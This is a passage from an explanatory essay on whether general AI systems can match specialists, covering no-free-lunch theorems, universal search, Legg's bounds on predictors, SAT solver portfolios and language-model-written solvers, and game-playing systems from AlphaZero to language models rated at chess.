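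Some researchers reject the preference for simplicity as a general principle. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence as average performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. Wolpert argues that arguments for favoring simplicity assume a particular distribution of problems and so do not contradict his theorem. He is right about the mathematics, but Goldblum and colleagues instead measure the data that people actually have.

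### The quarrel over general intelligence

Several writers have taken the theorems to mean that a generalist must lose to specialists. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* responds to two of them, the technology writer Kevin Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Kelly compares a general mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many things but none of them very well. Hoel pictures mental abilities as sliders, where pushing one up mostly pulls others down. The essay argues that abilities tend to go together in people, and that many human limits come from biological constraints, such as the energy a brain uses and the width of the birth canal.

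The theorems don't support the sliders either, because they constrain only total performance over all problems. In the eight-function example, the rule "same as the last answer" does well on 000 and 111 but badly on 010 and 101, which doesn't matter if nobody ever needs 010 or 101. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI safety, likewise argues that a general AI only has to work in our universe, and that the problems on which it does worse may be random or designed to trick it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made a similar argument in a 2017 reply to the AI researcher François Chollet.

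Armstrong, in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, also finds the no-free-lunch theorems uninteresting as they stand, since an intelligence that does well in most environments would be enough. He asks whether a stronger theorem might show that a generalist is pitifully inadequate next to a specialist even on ordinary problems, but he doesn't offer one. Such a theorem would have to account for which problems occur and the resources needed to solve them, and the no-free-lunch theorems leave out both.

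The argument became a public quarrel in December 2025. As The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said that human intelligence is highly specialised and that our sense of being general is "simply an illusion". He gave the example of chess, which even the best people play poorly compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play.

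Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system must specialise to some degree around what it is learning. But he said the architecture of a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all.

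LeCun and Hassabis were partly using different standards. LeCun's chess example shows that people are beaten in some domains, and Hassabis was talking about what a system can learn, so their points can both be true. However, Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is weak support for his point. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory is also a Turing machine and can run any program that someone gives it, but learning requires a system to find the program.

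In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors published a longer answer, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that people are general in either sense. Even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, they argue, it has finite memory, time and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

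Arithmetic supports the claim that a mind can learn only a sliver of all possible functions. A yes/no function of 50 yes/no inputs has 2^50, or about 10^15, answers. If the answers have no pattern, storing them takes about 10^15 bits, so a memory of that size can hold only one such function. But the same limit applies to machines, and to a thousand specialists as much as to one generalist, so these blind spots are no reason to prefer many systems to one.

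### Testing the finite-energy argument

Goldfeder and colleagues have another argument that does favour specialists. A system with finite energy can spend it on a finite set of tasks or spread it over infinitely many. If it spreads the energy over infinitely many, the amount for each task approaches zero, so the specialised system should win. This argument is separate from the no-free-lunch theorem, though they present it as a restatement. The theorem doesn't involve energy and holds even for a learner with unlimited resources.

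The argument works if the list of tasks is infinite and each task needs some minimum effort of its own. On a finite list, sharing lets a training budget cover more tasks, just as it saved parameters in the earlier example. A budget that covers 10,000 unrelated tasks covers almost 50,000 if 80% of the effort for each task goes on things they all share. Infinitely many tasks remain out of reach in both cases, but nobody needs a system that can do infinitely many. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves restrict their goal to useful tasks, partly to exclude an endless supply of useless ones. On a restricted list, the energy available for each task does not approach zero.

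A specialist could still be better at its one task than a general system with the same total resources, since it can devote all of them to that task. The advantage shrinks if performance soon levels off, because most of the specialist's resources are then wasted. If the specialist runs out of examples to learn from, it may even do worse than a system that has learned something relevant from other tasks.

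Stein's paradox is a statistical result in favour of learning several things together. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) discuss it in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, although they prefer specialists. It applies to three or more quantities, even unrelated ones. If ten quantities are each measured once, with a normally distributed error of variance 1, and each measurement serves as the estimate of its own quantity, the expected squared errors add up to 10. Stein's method pulls all ten estimates towards a point chosen in advance, by an amount that depends on all the measurements. The expected total is then below 10 whatever the true values are, and it falls to 2 if they all lie at the chosen point.

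The paradox helps a generalist less than it first seems to. The total error falls, but the estimate of a particular quantity can get worse, and the improvement nearly disappears when the true values lie far from the chosen point. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues note, the result also ignores computation, and the joint method may need far more of it than separate ones. Still, the paradox shows that handling unrelated problems separately is not always best.

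Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with another when the two share structure, but they cite evidence that it can also interfere. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. Yet they allow that a single system might match a protein specialist if it specialised internally, for example by sending each kind of task to a different part of its network. A user could still use that one system for both jobs.

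In place of general intelligence, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at anything people can do and learn useful tasks that people cannot do at all. They would measure it by how fast it picks up new skills. This goal is close to what Hassabis means by general, with a demanding standard of speed added. The remaining substantive disagreement is whether one architecture will achieve it or whether it will take a variety of models working together.

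### One program for every well-defined problem

Hassabis's argument depends on a system being able to find the right program by itself. In the 1970s, Leonid Levin described a way to do this for any problem whose answers are quick to check. Factoring a large number is an example, since the factors can be checked by multiplying them.

Levin's universal search runs every possible program at once and checks whatever each one produces. It shares out its time by length. A program of l bits gets a fraction 2^−l of the total, so each extra bit halves a program's share. If some program of l bits finds the answer, the search finds an answer within

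2^l × (the program's running time + the time to check its answer).

The factor 2^l depends on the program, not on the size of the problem. For every problem of this type, one fixed method therefore matches the speed of the best specialized program up to a constant factor, even if nobody has discovered that program.

The factor is enormous for any program of useful length. It is 1,024 for a 10-bit program and about 1.6 × 10^60 for a 200-bit program, which holds as much information as 25 typed characters. If the 200-bit program ran in a billionth of a second, the guaranteed time would be about 10^51 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

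Earlier knowledge can shrink the factor. Suppose a system already has a library of components, and 150 of the 200 bits describe something in the library that it can call up with negligible computation. The search then has to find only 50 bits, and the factor falls to 2^50, or about 10^15, which is still large but 45 orders of magnitude smaller. If the localisation claim is true, a library built in other domains saves very few bits, so the factor for each new domain is again near 2^200. Because the factor grows exponentially with the number of bits to be found, even a modest amount of shared structure can decide whether a search is possible.

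Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002) removes the large multiplying factor and the need for quick checking. His program starts from a formal definition of a problem, such as a slow method known to be correct, and does three things in parallel.

1. It spends 10% of its time listing all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some other program always gives the right answer within a stated time limit.
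2. It spends another 10% calculating what those time limits come to for the input at hand.
3. It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit so far. It runs it for 1 step, then starts again and allows 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and switches whenever a faster program turns up.

Let t(x) be the proven time limit of any correct program on the input x. Hutter proves that his own program finishes within

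5 × t(x) + d × (the time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c do not depend on x. On large enough inputs the first term usually dominates, so the program is at most about five times slower than the fastest method that anyone could ever prove correct. Hutter's example is the multiplication of two tables of n by n numbers. The school method takes about 2n³ steps, and a cleverer one takes time proportional to n^2.81. When he wrote, nobody knew whether a method proportional to n² log n existed. If one does exist, with a proof, his program already matches it up to the factor of five and the added terms, although nobody has found the method.

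The extra running time is now in the constants. The constant c grows as 2 to the power of the length of the proof, so a 1,000-bit proof makes it larger than 10^300 steps. Hutter calls his bounds "tremendous" and admits they spoil the practical use of the program. He also says the theorem is no help at all with poorly specified problems. That excludes tasks such as recognising a face, where nobody has a formal definition of the right answer.

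Despite these costs, the theorem shows that one short program can, in principle, come close to the speed of every provably correct specialist on large enough inputs, for any problem with a formal definition. Irreducibility still limits the program, because it is as slow as any other when a problem has no shortcut. Like the search for coarse descriptions of automata, it looks for a separate shortcut to each problem. It carries nothing over from one problem to the next, so it does not rely on structure they share.

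### How complex a general predictor has to be

Levin's and Hutter's methods are short programs that achieve generality by running for vast amounts of time. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no short program can be general at prediction, even with unlimited time. In his setting, a predictor is a program that reads the start of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program for it.

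Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n. For any predictor, we can build a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the predictor's prediction, so the predictor gets every digit wrong. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a brief instruction to flip its output, so the sequence is barely more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n, and the predictor's complexity must therefore be at least about n.

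The predictor doesn't have to be much more complex than n either. Legg describes one only slightly longer than n bits that learns all these sequences. It runs every program of up to n bits and predicts the next digit using one that has matched the digits so far.

This favours the ensemble view of intelligence, towards which DragonGod leaned. No short formula can learn to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity, so a very general predictor has to contain a lot of specific information. But the theorem allows all of that information to sit in one system. To learn every sequence up to a complexity of a billion bits, a predictor needs about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. A network with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, holds 16,000 times as much. Such a network has enough room for the information, but its size alone does not give it the ability to learn all those sequences.

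Legg also found that sequences that only complex predictors can learn are extremely hard to compute. One short predictor eventually learns every sequence whose first n digits some program can generate in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large enough n. This class includes nearly anything that a practical process could produce. But the predictor works by brute force. To guess the digit after the hundredth, it runs every program of up to 100 bits for 2^101 steps each, or about 2^202 steps in all. The original difficulty returns under realistic time limits, because the flipping argument also works for measures of complexity that count computing time. Any practical predictor fails on some sequence that takes only a little more computation to generate than the predictor takes to run. However, that sequence is constructed to defeat the predictor, and the proof gives no reason to expect many like it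 in nature.

Legg remarks that the extra complexity must be information that a predictor cannot learn by watching the sequence. A programmer could write this information in, or a short learning algorithm could gather it from other data and so produce a large, complicated predictor. Data from other domains would help only if those domains had something in common with the new one, and the theorem does not establish whether they do.

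Legg proved that no consistent formal system can prove that any particular predictor learns everything up to a given level of complexity, once that level exceeds a threshold he puts at around 1,000 bits. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

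## Logic solvers, where different methods win on different problems

The design of logic solvers became mainly experimental long ago. Since 2002, researchers have entered their programs in a nearly annual competition to solve Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false, and a solver has to decide whether any assignment of values meets all the conditions. Each condition, called a clause, offers alternatives, such as "x is true or y is false", and the whole list is called a formula. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, mention software verification, circuit checking and combinatorial mathematics among the problems that people translate into SAT.

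Formulas with a common origin form a family, and each family is a small domain. The competition results therefore show how broadly one method works across these domains.

### Hard in theory, often easy in practice

A formula with 300 variables has 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible assignments. In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and every problem in it translates efficiently into SAT. A method that solved every formula in polynomial time could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but particular families of formulas may still have one.

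Size is a poor guide to which families those are. Sun, Ye and colleagues ran several solvers on 19 families in *AutoSAT*. Formulas in the hashtable-safety family average 11.7 million variables and 53.6 million clauses, yet MiniSat, a classic solver, solved all 20 in an average of a little over three minutes each. Another family comes from register allocation, in which a compiler assigns a program's values to a processor's few registers. Its formulas average only 381 variables, but MiniSat solved none of the 20 within 5,000 seconds each, and Kissat, a much more advanced solver, failed on most of them.

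### Two main methods

Almost all leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL).

1. Look for a clause whose alternatives have all failed except one. The last alternative must hold, so set its variable accordingly. Repeat until no clause forces anything more.
2. If every variable has a value and no clause has failed, report the solution. If some variables are still open, guess a value for one and go back to step 1.
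3. If a clause has failed completely, trace which guesses caused the failure and add a new clause that forbids that combination. Undo guesses to a point where the new clause forces a value, and go back to step 1.
4. If a clause fails when no guesses are in place, report that the formula has no solution.

Suppose a formula contains the clauses "x is false or y is true", "w is false or x is false or z is true", and "y is false or z is false". The solver guesses that w is true, then v, then x. The first two clauses now force y and z to be true, which violates the third. This conflict doesn't depend on v, so the solver learns the clause "w is false or x is false", returns to the point just after it guessed w, and sets x to false. The learned clause prevents the solver from setting both w and x to true again, which rules out 2^100 assignments in a formula with 102 variables.

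CDCL suits formulas from hardware and software, where one guess often fixes many other variables and the same few variables cause most of the failures. The short clauses it learns from these failures rule out large parts of the search.

Local search starts from a complete assignment and tries to repair it.

1. Give every variable a random value.
2. If every clause holds, report the solution.
3. Otherwise, pick a failed clause and flip one of its variables. Usually choose the flip that breaks the fewest other clauses, and sometimes choose at random. Go back to step 2.
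4. After many flips without success, start again from a new random assignment.

Local search cannot show that a formula has no solution. It works well when a solution exists and reducing the number of unsatisfied clauses usually brings the solver closer to one. According to Sun and colleagues, it can compete with CDCL on random formulas and on hard combinatorial ones. Random formulas have little of the structure that makes CDCL's learned clauses useful. Kissat and other recent solvers combine the two methods, so a single solver that wins a competition often uses both.

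Some formulas that defeat CDCL are easy for other methods. A parity condition requires, for example, that an odd number of the variables a, b and c be true. Systems of such conditions can force CDCL into exponentially long proofs. In tests by Sun and colleagues, MiniSat and Kissat each solved only one of the ten Tseitin formulas, a family based on parity. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous linear equations, solves systems of parity conditions in polynomial time, but it handles only linear equations.

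A general method can sometimes incorporate a specialized method's shortcut. Paul Beame and Glenn Sun extend CDCL to guess and learn parity conditions as well as ordinary clauses, in a paper in Ignatiev and Szeider's *29th International Conference on Theory and Applications of Satisfiability Testing (SAT 2026)*. Their prototype's running time on Tseitin formulas appears to grow almost polynomially.

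### How much an ideal choice would gain

Researchers use a "virtual best solver", an imaginary program that runs whichever real solver is fastest on each formula, to measure how much choosing the right solver helps. Green and colleagues report that it would have beaten the winner of every SAT competition so far.

*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists AE-Kissat-MAB as the overall winner, with 327 of 400 formulas solved. Of those, 173 had a solution and 154 did not. CaDiCaL did better on formulas without a solution, solving 161. Always choosing the better of these two solvers for each formula would therefore have solved at least 334, seven more than the winner alone. An ideal choice among all 26 entrants might have gained more, though many were variants of Kissat and presumably failed on similar formulas.

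Differences between solvers are clearer family by family. Green and colleagues compared the overall winners of 2023 to 2026 on 189 families, and each was the best of the four on 17% to 32% of them. Rankings also depend on the time limit. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) re-examines a competition with a limit of 5,000 seconds per formula, and finds that the fourth-ranked solver would usually have come first if the limit had been below about 1,000 seconds.

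SATzilla, which researchers at the University of British Columbia developed in the 2000s, exploits these differences with a portfolio, or collection, of solvers. For each new formula, it measures features such as the ratio of clauses to variables, then uses a model trained on past running times to pick a solver. On the 600 application formulas of the 2012 SAT Challenge, the best version of SATzilla solved 531. The best entrant outside the SATzilla family solved 499 and the virtual best solver 568, so SATzilla closed nearly half the gap between them.

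### One selector with three methods

An example shows why a selector can succeed where no single solver does. Suppose formulas come equally often from three families, and three solvers have these invented success rates.

| | Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver A | 90% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Solver B | 15% | 85% | 20% | 40% |
| Solver C | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
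| Selector | 90% | 85% | 40% | about 72% |

The three methods tie overall, which resembles the no-free-lunch theorems on a small scale. A single system beats all three by recognising each problem's family and running A on the first, B on the second and C on the third. It solves (90 + 85 + 40) / 3, or about 72%, of the problems. This works even if the solvers have nothing in common, so the localisation claim could be entirely true of them.

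The selector has to choose a solver for each formula using features that are quick to compute, without solving the formula first. If it picks the right solver four times in five, and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, it solves about 62% of the formulas. If it is right only one time in three, that falls back to 40%. Sometimes the relevant feature is hard to compute. In 2025, the better choice between AE-Kissat-MAB and CaDiCaL depended partly on whether the formula had a solution, which is what the solver was meant to determine.

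A system can also skip recognition, run all three solvers for a third of the time each, and accept the first answer that passes a check. This loses few successes if most of them come early. It can even do better than 72% if the solvers succeed on different formulas within a family.

A strong solver can, however, rely mostly on one method. MallobSat won the 2025 parallel track by solving 337 formulas. *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), a news item from SAtRes, the research group behind the solver, calls it "not a portfolio solver". Nearly all its threads run CDCL and share the clauses they learn, while a few run local search.

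A selector is weakest on a new family of problems that none of its solvers suits. It then needs a new solver, and until recently a person had to write one. *Deeply Optimizing the SAT Solver for the IC3 Algorithm* (2025) describes a hand-written solver for one method of checking hardware designs. The hardware checker settled 392 cases with this solver and 364 with a strong general-purpose one.

### Language models as solver writers

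The first attempts to automate this work changed small parts of existing solvers. In *SolSearch*, Sheng and Huang (2025) had a language model rewrite solver code by trial and error, which improved the competition score of Z3, a widely used solver, by 11%. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar approach improved on leading solvers by 30% across a range of datasets.

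In the AutoSAT experiments, Sun and colleagues started from EasySAT, a basic CDCL solver of about 500 lines, and let OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite nine functions that control choices such as which variable to guess next and which learned clauses to delete. For each family of formulas, the model proposed up to 60 changes. The program tried each change on 70% of the formulas and kept it if the solver did at least as well as before. Sun and colleagues used the other 30% as a test set.

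The competition score is the average running time, with an unsolved formula counting as twice the time limit. On the test formulas for register allocation, EasySAT scored 10,000 seconds, which means it solved nothing. The rewritten version scored 1,819, and Kissat scored 8,890. On the Tseitin formulas and one other family, rewriting EasySAT didn't improve its score. The rewritten solvers beat Kissat on four of the 19 families, three of them narrowly. Since Sun and colleagues ran a separate search for each family and tested the result only on that family, their experiments can't show whether the gains carry over to other families.

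*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes SATLUTION, a system meant to produce one better general solver. Language-model agents started with five solvers from the 2024 competition and planned and wrote changes over 70 cycles. The rules forbade portfolios and tricks for particular formulas. Each new version first had to compile and give correct answers, with a valid proof whenever it reported that no solution exists. It then ran on all 400 formulas from 2024, and the results guided the next cycle.

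On the 2025 formulas, which were not used in this process, the best version solved 347. The official winner and runner-up solved 334 and 331 on the same computers. The gains held on new formulas, both with and without solutions. Some of these formulas probably came from new families, since 184 of the 400 were new submissions, but the comparison doesn't separate new families from old ones. Yu and colleagues call the 2025 winners human-designed, but Green and colleagues note that the winning team had also used language models to improve its code, so the contest was not simply between machines and people.

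Green and colleagues instead had an agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas. For each family, the agent was given 80% of the formulas, two hours and at most ten rounds of evaluation. A solver cost $37 on average. On the remaining formulas, the new solvers beat the best of the four past winners for that family in 121 of the 189 families. Scores improved by a factor of 12 (geometric mean), or 5 if the time to check the answers counts.

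Many specialists recovered the original problem from the formula. One detected that its formulas described placing rooks on a chessboard, and proved that they had no solution because there were more rooks than the rows could hold. This count takes almost no time, whereas a general solver works only with the clauses and may search for hours. The same idea works for register allocation, which is a form of graph colouring.

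The specialists usually did about as well on new formulas from their own family as on those the agent had seen. But one was 10,000 times worse than the general solvers because a test formula had its variables renamed and its clauses reordered, which the agent had never seen in that family.

Only 27 of the 189 specialists attempted more than half of the families outside their own, and about 97% included a check for formulas without the expected structure. Only 134 were the best specialist for their own family, so some shortcuts did carry over, probably between related families. Overall, the results fit the localisation claim well.

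Yet a single program could contain all these specialists. Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred of their early specialists into a general-purpose solver, which won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition, apparently the ranking for formulas that have a solution. The check that rejects formulas unfamiliar to a specialist also makes it easier to combine with others, because it handles part of the selection.

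The overall winner was a different program, satsuma-iter+kissat, which solved 276 formulas according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). It pairs Kissat with a tool that looks for symmetries, such as registers that could swap places without changing the problem. In the conference volume edited by Ignatiev and Szeider, the tool's developers report that a new version improved CaDiCaL's score by 22% on the 2025 competition formulas. Symmetry is a plausible example of shared structure because the same tool finds it in formulas from different sources, but the 22% is an average and could come mostly from a few families of formulas.

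Shared structure also shows up in the agent that wrote the specialists. The same model wrote solvers for all 189 families. It resembles the agent imagined by the commenter on DragonGod's essay, which makes specialised processes as it needs them. Green and colleagues found at least forty strategies in its solvers, but no new algorithms. The agent drew on decades of published work and matched known methods to the problems they suited. That published work is like the library of components that made Levin's search shorter.

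Agents have also written solvers for formulas that contain functions or numbers as well as true/false values. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) obtained a competitive one without any human-written code. *Vibe-Coded and Tuned* (2026) presents another, for linear arithmetic, that outperforms the winner of that track in the field's 2026 competition. Its developers could not rule out that the model had learned from the code of existing solvers. The same doubt applies to Green's families, which come from more than twenty years of public competitions. A harder test would use a family for which no suitable method has been published.

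All this work was easier because answers are quick to check. Anyone can test a claimed solution by substituting its values, and a small verified program can check a proof that no solution exists, so users do not have to trust code that a model wrote. The selector that runs every solver and keeps the first correct answer also depends on quick checking. Where nobody can check answers quickly, a system would have to rely much more on recognising the right method in advance.

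## Board and video games: one algorithm, many networks, or one network

Unlike a SAT solution, a chess move has no quick check, and usually only the rest of the game shows whether it was good. But every game ends in a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games, so a learner can produce its own examples. People describe several systems as a single AI for many games. In some, the games share only a training algorithm, while in others one network plays them all.

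### A separate network for each game

AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It starts with the rules of a game and a network with random weights. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates the final result. Training repeats three steps.

1. Before each move, a search explores the moves that the network considers likely, estimates the positions they lead to, and spends more time on those that turn out well.
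2. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself, using the search to choose its moves.
3. It adjusts the network so that its probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results.

The search plays better than the network alone, so the network always has something better to imitate. An improved network then makes the search stronger.

In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It won 91% of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go specialist. A general algorithm therefore beat programs that experts had refined for one game over many years. But DeepMind trained a new network for each game, and the chess network could not take a Go board as input. The localisation claim could be true of everything these networks learned.

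AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out where each move leads. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, learns a substitute for the rules. One part of it turns the board or screen into an internal state, another predicts how an action will change that state and what reward will follow, and a third suggests actions and estimates future rewards. The search runs entirely on these predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and also learned 57 Atari video games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%, its median Atari score was 2,041%, compared with 1,920% for the previous best agent.

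MuZero still scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to complete a long series of correct actions before earning any points. Its training was general enough for dozens of games but depended on reaching some reward by chance.

Such algorithms often need new settings for each kind of task. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, used one configuration for more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and *Minecraft*. Like MuZero, it learns a model of its surroundings. It then trains on sequences the model predicts, using one network to choose actions and another to estimate how much reward will follow.

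Fixed settings are difficult partly because rewards differ so much in size. DreamerV3 compresses large numbers with the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1),

which turns a reward of 1 into about 0.7 and a reward of 10,000 into about 9.2. The same learning rate can then work for both.

With these settings, DreamerV3 matched or beat methods that experts had tuned for particular groups of tasks. It did better on a set of three-dimensional mazes and puzzles than earlier agents that had ten times as much experience. It was also the first system to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* without human examples, although the researchers had made blocks easier to break. EfficientZero, another method, did better on a test that allows only about two hours of play for each Atari game. DreamerV3 is good evidence that one learning algorithm can learn to play many games competently, but it too trained a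 new network for each task.

### Hundreds of tasks in one network

Gato, which DeepMind released in 2022, is a single network of 1.2 billion parameters trained on 604 tasks. It could play Atari games, describe pictures, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. DeepMind converted words, pieces of images, button presses and joint movements into one kind of sequence, and trained the network to predict the next item. For the games, Gato learned mostly by imitating specialist agents that had already been trained to play.

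Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on 450 of the 604 tasks. Loukides (2022) noted in *Closer to AGI?* that it was generally worse than single-function models. The most useful comparison is with a network of the same design that DeepMind trained only on Atari games. That network beat the average human in 44 of 51 games, while Gato did so in 23.

The gap could mean that the tasks interfered with one another, as in Armstrong's imagined world where combining two minds weakens both. It could also mean that Gato was too small, which was DeepMind's explanation. DeepMind had limited Gato's size so that it could control a robot in real time. Testing a larger Gato would have helped to tell which explanation was right.

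Later results show that one network can play several board games at a high level. In late 2024, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a language model trained on chess, a chess variant with shuffled starting positions, Connect Four and Hex. The model reached grandmaster strength at chess with a search that used its own predictions of how the board would change.

Among general-purpose models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is the strongest candidate, assuming one network chooses its moves in every game. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared 39 language models at ten games on Kaggle Game Arena, where models play each other. Carbon came first overall, well ahead of Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2. The poker results end on 8 October and Carbon came out in November, so its lead apparently rests on the other nine games.

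### How well language models play chess

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the position and the moves so far as text, and the model replies with a move. The model has no tools and no list of legal moves. If it makes an illegal move, it gets three more attempts, and it loses the game if those are all illegal too.

Plomecka and colleagues turn the results into Elo ratings. If one player is rated D points above another, its expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

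1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 200 points therefore means scoring about 76%. These are some of the November 2026 ratings. The weakest model in each game has a rating of 0, so ratings can only be compared within a column.

| Model | Chess | Checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 1375 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 1328 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 1319 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1134 | 878 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 693 | 1162 |
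| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 885 |

Carbon should score about 77% against GPT-6 Astra at chess. GPT-5.6 Sol should score about 93% against Claude Opus 5 at chess but only 16% at checkers, although the two have similar ratings over all ten games. Across all 39 models, the rank correlation between chess and checkers is about 0.66, where 1 means the same order in both games and 0 means no relation. Models that are better at one game are usually better at the other, but the two games need partly different skills, or at least different training, even though both are played on the same 64 squares.

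Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested models available in February 2026 and found a larger difference between chess and poker. Gemini 3 Pro led at chess but lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 won the most.

None of these ratings can be compared directly with a human's. The website *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a small independent project, estimates human-scale ratings by having models play engines of known strength. It puts Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243 on the scale of the chess site Lichess, or roughly 2130 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, which is the level of a strong club player. That estimate is based on only 13 games and has a 95% interval of about 2040 to 2450. GPT-6 Astra, with 61 games, is at about 2000 on the Lichess scale.

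Progress has been fast. Fifteen language-model entries on the same site now have higher ratings than Maia-1900, an engine trained to play like a human of moderate strength. As recently as December 2025, *LLM Chess* (2025) reported that many leading models had trouble finishing games or winning consistently against a weak opponent.

The ratings also depend on the test. GPT-5.5 is ninth of 39 at chess on Game Arena, but the website rates its high-effort setting at 378, slightly below a program that moves at random. The website allows one retry instead of three and uses a different move notation. About 97% of GPT-5.5's moves there are legal. If errors are independent, a player with that rate makes at least one illegal move in 70% of 40-move games. The tests therefore partly measure how reliably a model follows the rules.

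Dedicated engines are still far ahead. Stockfish has passed 3700 Elo, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*. Engine ratings come mostly from games between engines, so they are not exactly comparable to FIDE ratings. If they were, a player rated 2130 would expect to score about one point in 8,000 games against Stockfish.

### What an engine has that a language model lacks

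An engine combines a search with an evaluation, a quick estimate of who is winning. The search follows sequences of possible moves and replies, then evaluates the positions at the end. It assumes each side will choose the moves that are best for itself.

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting both sides, would mean examining 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, positions. Engines avoid most of this work. Once they find a reply that makes a move worse than an alternative they have already examined, they can skip the other replies to that move. In the best case, this cuts the number of positions to about 86,000 without changing the answer.

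The evaluation is a shortcut that estimates the result without playing out the game. It is often wrong, but the search makes up for many of its errors. Evaluation and search can partly replace each other. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but it had a better evaluation and searched more selectively.

Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, contrasts this kind of calculation with the pattern recognition that language models rely on to narrow down the moves they consider. Language models can reason in words about what might happen next, but this is slow. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 16,000 tokens, or pieces of text, per chess move, which cost about 16 cents. If it needs even 50 tokens to describe a position, it can consider only a few hundred positions per move.

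An engine also stores the exact position and generates only legal moves. A language model has to work out the position from the text, and small mistakes can ruin its analysis. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish to track the games. The models were about equal in the opening, where memorised moves help, but the gaps between them widened in the middle of the game. Weaker models also made more illegal moves as the game went on, often by failing to get their king out of check.

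In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose model with 8 billion parameters extra training on chess, and it performed nearly as well as much larger reasoning models. An earlier version of the paper, *ChessArena* (2025), shows that the model had learned a good deal about which moves are strong but had not reliably learned which are legal. With a list of legal moves, it ranked fifth and lost no games. Without the list, it ranked 28th and lost nine games, all by forfeit, after an average of six moves.

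Search isn't always necessary for strong play. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network of 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's evaluations of positions from 10 million games. Without searching, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. A network far smaller than today's language models can therefore hold enough knowledge to play chess very well. General-purpose models may play worse mainly because their developers haven't trained them as heavily on chess.

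### Is Magnus Carlsen bad at chess?

Goldfeder and colleagues develop LeCun's chess example by asking whether Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest player in history, is good at chess. They answer that, compared with the best computers, he clearly is not. They add that it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays much better than he does.

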